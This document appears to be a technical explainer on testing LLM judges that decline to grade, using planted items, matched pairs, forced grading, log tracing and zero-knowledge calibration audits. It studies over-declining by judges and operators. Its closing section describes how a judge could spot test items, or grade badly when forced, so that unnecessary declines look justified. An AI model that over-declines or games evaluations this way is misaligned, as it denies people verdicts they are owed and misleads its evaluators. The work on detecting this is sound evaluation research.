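The judge failed 20 of model A's 80 graded plans, so $s = 0.25$. If human labels show that $t = 0.80$ and $f = 0.05$, then $\theta = 0.20/0.75$, or about 27%. That makes about 59 of the 80 plans good, instead of 60. Adding the 20 declined plans gives a range of 59% to 79%. The correction lowers the range slightly but leaves it 20 points wide, because it accounts only for wrong verdicts, not missing ones. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that if the error rates are known only within limits, those limits translate into bounds on the true rate. This would widen the range further.

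Estimates of $t$ and $f$ from a few dozen labels can be badly off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *constrained maximum likelihood*. The method fits $\theta$, $t$ and $f$ jointly to a small set of answers graded by both people and the judge, and a much larger set graded only by the judge. It keeps $t$ and $f$ within ranges that the human labels make plausible.

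In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the simple version of the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. These figures correspond to reductions of roughly 5% and 16% in the typical size of an error, so the simple version is only a modest improvement. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce. If the plausible ranges are wrong, the estimate is biased, and collecting more judge verdicts won't fix it. The method also handles only pass-or-fail grades.

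For a judge that declines, the more important assumption is that both sets are independent samples of the same model's answers. If the evaluator removes declined items first, the method estimates the failure rate only among gradable answers, no matter how many labels are available. Shen and colleagues suggest extending the method to judges with more than two possible grades, and "declined" could be one of those grades. But a declined item has no pass or fail grade to correct, so people would have to grade some of the declined items to estimate the failure rate for that group.

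## How to verify that a judge declines when it should

Having specialists grade a sample of declined items corrects the published score, but it doesn't show whether the judge was right to decline them. Testers can check a verdict by comparing it with a specialist's, but a declined item has no verdict to compare. They have to find out what verdict the judge would have given, or use items for which they already know whether the judge should grade or decline.

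*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) calls the missing quantity the *counterfactual score*, which is how well a model would have done if it hadn't been allowed to decline. The paper simulates two simple classifiers that could decline. The last column follows from the other three.

| Classifier | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted items | Accuracy if it had to answer everything | Accuracy on declined items |
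|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| B | 62% | 81% | 74% | about 63% |

A gained nothing by declining, because it would have been just as accurate on the items it declined, while B would have been much less accurate on the items it declined. But an outsider normally sees only the first two figures, which make A look like the more careful classifier.

Choe and colleagues show that an outsider can estimate how accurate a model would have been on the items it declined only if every item has some chance of getting an answer. If a model always declines a certain kind of item, its published answers would look the same whether it was perfect or hopeless on those items.

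### Planted items

One way around this is to plant items whose gradability is known:

1. Take treatment plans that specialists have graded, with all the evidence needed to grade them.
2. Make ungradable twins of some of them by deleting a necessary fact, as in the training recipe.
3. Ask other specialists, who don't know which plans have changed, whether they can grade each one.
4. Mix the plans into the judge's ordinary work.
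5. Report how many ungradable plans the judge declined and how many gradable ones it graded.

Without the gradable plans, a judge that declined everything would get full marks.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes test items like this for models that answer questions. It contains maths and science problems, along with copies that have everything before the final question removed. The third step matters because deleting text doesn't always make an item unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* excludes one existing set of web-search questions because many could be answered without the context.

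Planted items can also be too easy to decline. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tested a fact-checking system on 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". The system returned the right label for 49 claims when it searched small collections of passages, most of which contained nothing about the claim's subject, but for only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. Pages on the right subject apparently led the system to take a side, even though, according to the labels, they didn't settle the claim. (The researchers didn't check whether some of these new verdicts were justified.) A planted plan should therefore keep related material. If the kidney function test is missing but a kidney scan remains, the judge has to notice that the scan doesn't determine the dose.

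Missing evidence is easy to plant, but a judge's ignorance isn't, since only its own errors reveal it.

### Matched pairs

A stricter version scores planted items in pairs. Each pair contains a complete plan and a copy without one necessary fact, and the judge gets credit only if it grades the first and declines the second. A judge that declines at random with probability $q$, ignoring the content, gets both right with probability

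$$q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

It can't score above 25% on average, and a judge that always grades or always declines scores 0%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built 263 such pairs for AI agents that carry out tasks, rather than for judges. In one version of a pair, the agent has to find the boarding pass for booking STN-48291 in an inbox and save the ticket. The other version leaves out the booking number, and the inbox contains several plausible emails, so the agent should ask which one the user means.

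| Agent | Acted when it should | Declined when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

The top two agents have almost the same paired score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro more often failed to decline when it should have, while Claude Opus 4.7 more often failed tasks it should have completed. An evaluator should report the results for each half of the pair as well as the paired score.

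Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used the same design on judges, comparing their verdicts with and without the source material. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI replied that the passages it had found didn't include this information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

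Three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone, and chance is 0.5. This experiment could also test declining if the judges were given that option. They should then decline most items without the source and far fewer with it.

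The same experiments suggest that the deletion has to be precise. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% of the errors it found with the full source. Deleting a passage at random would therefore often leave an item gradable.

Agreement among judges can't confirm that an item is gradable. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, agreement among three judges fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the marking rules, and to 0.47 without the model answer. Even then, the judges agreed with each other more than the human examiners did (0.36), although the examiners had both documents.

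A judge can also change its decision by chance. In the fact-checking study, the judge received the same request twice for each of the 293 claims and changed its verdict on 20. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests answering models on matched questions, runs each question three times and reports the spread. Anyone testing a judge should do the same, because a difference within a pair means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same item.

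### Forced grading

Forced grading tests the judge's declines on real items, including those it declines because it lacks knowledge:

1. Draw a random sample of the plans the judge declined and another of those it graded.
2. Obtain the judge's verdicts on the declined plans. If it declined because its confidence fell below a threshold, the verdicts already exist. Otherwise, ask again without the option to decline.
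3. Have specialists grade both samples without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which plans it declined.
4. Compare the judge's accuracy on the two samples.

Suppose a judge grades 800 of 1,000 plans with 93% accuracy and declines the other 200. Here are two possible results of forcing it to grade those 200.

| | 60% accuracy on declined plans | 91% accuracy on declined plans |
|---|---|---|
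| Accuracy if it had graded everything | 86.4% | 92.6% |
| Wrong verdicts avoided by declining | 80 | 18 |
| Right verdicts lost by declining | 120 | 182 |

In the first case the judge's declines are useful, because the plans it declined were much harder for it to grade. In the second it is over-declining, giving up about ten right verdicts for every wrong one it avoids. If a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1 and a declined plan as a loss of 0.2, declining 200 plans adds up to a loss of 40. That is worthwhile in the first case, where it prevents 80 errors, but not in the second, where it prevents 18. If a declined plan counted as a loss of only 0.05, declining would be worthwhile in both cases.

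A sample of 100 declined plans is enough to tell these cases apart, since it gives 60% to within about 10 points or 91% to within about 6. (Certifying a low error rate takes more labels.)

If 91% of the declined plans are good, a judge that passes all of them is 91% accurate even though it can't tell good plans from bad. Whoever tests the judge should therefore also calculate Youden's index on those plans, which is the share of good plans the judge passes minus the share of bad plans it passes. If the index is near zero, the judge was right to decline them despite its high accuracy.

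The average can also hide differences between groups of plans. If a judge is right on 98% of 150 declined plans and 70% of the other 50, its overall accuracy is 91%. It should have graded the 150, but perhaps not the 50. Separating the plans by the judge's stated reason for declining, or by field of medicine, may reveal the difference.

*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) combines accepted and declined items into one number, *classification quality*, which is the share of items that the model either gets right and accepts or gets wrong and declines. The judge scores 82.4% in the first case and 76.2% in the second. It would have scored higher in both cases by grading everything, because losing a right verdict counts the same as giving a wrong one. By that standard, a pass-or-fail judge that is better than chance on every kind of item should never decline.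 The two separate accuracies are more useful because evaluators can decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters.

A judge may grade differently when the option to decline disappears from its prompt. The condition that Choe and colleagues identify suggests keeping the option and having the system reveal its verdict on a random 10% of the items it would otherwise decline. If it would have declined 1,000 plans, the auditor gets about 100 verdicts to check. Choe and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses may need a policy that enforces this. The revealed verdicts should go only to the auditor, because the judge was least sure about them.

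At least two specialists should grade each declined plan, to identify the ones on which specialists disagree too.

### Tracing a decline to its cause

Forced grading can reveal that a system declines too much without revealing why. To find the cause, the evaluator needs a log of the evidence the judge received, its full output, its verdict before any further processing, and the final result. The evaluator can then check, in order:

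1. whether the model refused for safety reasons or returned unreadable output
2. whether a threshold or rule removed a verdict the judge had given
3. whether the necessary evidence was missing
4. if none of these applies, what reason the judge gave for declining

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, published in November 2026, shows why the second check matters. A judge read up to eight passages about a claim, gave a verdict and recorded whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. A program then changed the verdict to "not enough information" if it broke any of several rules. For instance, a verdict of "supported" needed at least one passage marked as supporting.

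One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this and marked the passage as refuting it, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". In the final results, this clerical error looks the same as a judge declining because it had too little evidence.

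The system declined 34 claims that had definite answers. The judge had received all the annotated evidence for 33 of these, and rules caused 18 of those 33 refusals. One rule, which checked whether the evidence established who had said something, caused eight of the 18. Words such as "declared" triggered it, and so did the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", because the program read "states" as a verb. Over the whole test, this rule removed ten verdicts, seven of them correct. A rule about conflicting evidence removed five verdicts, all of them wrong.

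The researchers also gave ten judges identical evidence. The rules removed 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones, for a net loss of 35 correct verdicts out of 2,930 (about 1.2%), though one judge alone lost 15. Removing the rules would not have prevented most of the declines on claims with definite answers, because 391 of those 476 were the judges' own. Some of those 391 may have been justified, since the researchers didn't check whether the evidence in this experiment was complete.

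Better rules could recover some of the verdicts that the program declined. It declined all 27 cases in which the judge's verdict contradicted its own assessment of every passage it was confident about. In 19 of those cases, the verdict implied by those assessments would have given the correct label.

The cause is harder to establish when the decline is the judge's own. In one case, a passage called a film science fiction, and the judge declined to conclude that the film wasn't horror, although the annotators had accepted that inference. Whether this is over-declining depends on how much proof the evaluator wants, so the instructions should specify which inferences the judge may make. When the evidence conflicts, a question in a fresh conversation, like the one Xu used, can test whether the judge is able to recognise the conflict.

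### Checking the model that detects declines

A program can count a judge's declines if the judge marks them in a separate field. If the judge writes prose instead, testers usually have another model decide whether each response is a decline, and that model makes mistakes too. The published checks of these detector models below come from tests of models that answer questions or carry out tasks, so a detector for judges would need its own checks.

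Kirichenko and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to detect when an answering model had declined. They labelled 300 responses by hand, refined the detector on half of them and tested it on the other half. It classified 88% of the test responses correctly. It found 83% of the declines, and 86% of the responses it flagged were declines. These figures imply that it also flagged about 9% of the responses that weren't declines, so on similar responses a model that never declined would appear to decline about 9% of the time.

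Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to detect declines by agents. Its labels differed from the majority label of three human annotators on only 4 of 200 responses, and all four were false detections of a decline. About 64 of the 200 were declines, so roughly 6% of the declines it detected were false. The three annotators had co-written the paper, but three outsiders later labelled 80 more responses, and the detector's labels differed from their majority on two.

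The prompts for both detectors included whether the model was supposed to decline, with a warning that this information might be wrong. When a decline was expected, this hint could bias the detector towards counting a vague response as a decline, which would make the tested model look better. Liu and colleagues found that a different hint, the task category, changed about 1.5% of decisions. It is safer to hide the expected behaviour, especially since Yin's automatic and blind ratings differed so much.

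The choice of detector can also change the results. When Liu and colleagues tried two other models in place of GPT-5.4 as the detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro's paired score was 55.1% with one and 64.2% with the other. That difference is larger than the gap between the first and third agents in their ranking.

Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because detectors can make the same mistakes. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three detectors agreed with each other 92.3% of the time on average, but two of them were Llama 4 models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports a more informative comparison, between its main detector and labels made without access to the detector's decisions. The detector matched the labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies from answering models, while a fixed rule based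 on the reply's first sentence matched only 83.8%.

### Auditing an operator that might over-decline on purpose

An outside auditor may not have access to the judge's logs, and the company operating the judge may benefit when it declines. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check against operators that deny people a service and falsely claim the model was uncertain. The check tests calibration, because a model with falsely low confidence will be right more often than its confidence suggests.

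The check uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. It has four inputs: the operator's secret model, a reference set of labelled items, a number of confidence bins, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy that the auditor will tolerate, $\alpha$. The proof then works like this:

1. The operator *commits* to the model. This works like a sealed envelope, in that the operator can't change the model afterwards and the auditor can't see it.
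2. The operator runs the model on every reference item and proves that each prediction and its confidence came from the committed model.
3. The operator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin, the protocol keeps hidden totals of the predictions, their confidence and the number that are right.
4. The operator proves whether every bin satisfies
$$\left|\,\text{accuracy in the bin} - \text{average confidence in the bin}\,\right| \le \alpha$$
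5. The auditor learns only whether the model passed or failed.

Suppose the reference set has 1,000 plans, and the judge grades 50 of them with an average confidence of 0.55 but gets 47 right. Its accuracy in that bin is 94%, a gap of 0.39, so it fails if $\alpha$ is 0.1. If every other bin were perfect, the expected calibration error would still be only about 0.02, which looks excellent. Checking each bin separately reveals large gaps that affect too few items to change the average much. In one of the paper's experiments on loan data, the manipulated model had an expected calibration error of only 0.029, but the gap in the affected bin was 0.11. Its overall accuracy was almost unchanged, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

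The result depends heavily on who picks the reference data. Letting the operator supply the set is less work because it already has suitable data, but the auditor then has to trust that the data are representative. If the auditor supplies the set, the operator can't make the test easier by leaving out awkward items. But even an honest auditor can miss the affected group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of that group from the reference set, the manipulation became much harder to detect. An auditor who suspects that a judge wrongly declines plans for rare metabolic diseases needs plenty of those plans in the set, with reliable labels.

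A failed check doesn't prove that the operator did anything wrong, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. Many of the language-model judges tested on JudgeBench had average calibration errors above 10 points, so they would fail at $\alpha = 0.1$ without any manipulation. These judges are usually overconfident, while deliberate over-declining appears as underconfidence, so an auditor could check only for underconfidence. Small bins can also fail by chance. With 25 items in a bin and a true accuracy of 55%, measured accuracy will typically be off by about 10 points.

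Passing also doesn't prove that the judge declines the right items, because calibration alone can't fix errors in ranking, as Rabanser explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). The proof covers only the model's confidence, so the auditor would also have to inspect any threshold or rule applied afterwards.

Running time is another obstacle. The proof took less than a second per item for small models on tabular data, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication for an image model. At that rate, 1,000 reference items would take almost four days. Even a small language model is far larger than that image model, so this method isn't yet practical for most judges. For now, an auditor would do better to require verdicts on a random share of declined items and have specialists grade them, separately for each group that might be affected.

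### What each test can establish

| Test | Can establish | Can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Planted items | Whether the judge declines when a known fact is missing | Whether it declines when it lacks knowledge |
| Matched pairs | Whether the missing fact changes the judge's decision | How often such gaps occur in real work |
| Forced grading | Whether the judge is less accurate on the items it declines | Whether a decline was right when specialists disagree |
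| Tracing through logs | Which part of the system caused the decline | Whether the decline was justified |
| Calibration proof | Whether the committed model's confidence matches its accuracy on the reference items | Whether it does so on other items, or whether any mismatch was deliberate |

Results from planted items and matched pairs also carry over to real work only if the judge treats the test items like ordinary work. A plan with an obvious hole in it may look like a test, and a public benchmark may have been in the judge's training data. A judge could then decline every planted item correctly and still guess on real plans. Liu and colleagues' method can generate new pairs automatically, which helps with leaked items but doesn't stop the pairs from looking artificial. An evaluator can ask people or another model to pick out the planted items from a mixed set. If they do better than chance,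 the judge may be able to recognize the planted items too.

Making the judge grade real items it has declined is harder to evade, because the judge declines before the auditor selects the item. But the request for a verdict may look like a test to the judge, and if it then graded badly, its unnecessary declines would look justified. Having the judge record a verdict on every item before it decides whether to decline makes that request unnecessary. An operator can also recognise a test, so an auditor using the calibration proof should reveal the reference items only after the operator has committed to the model.
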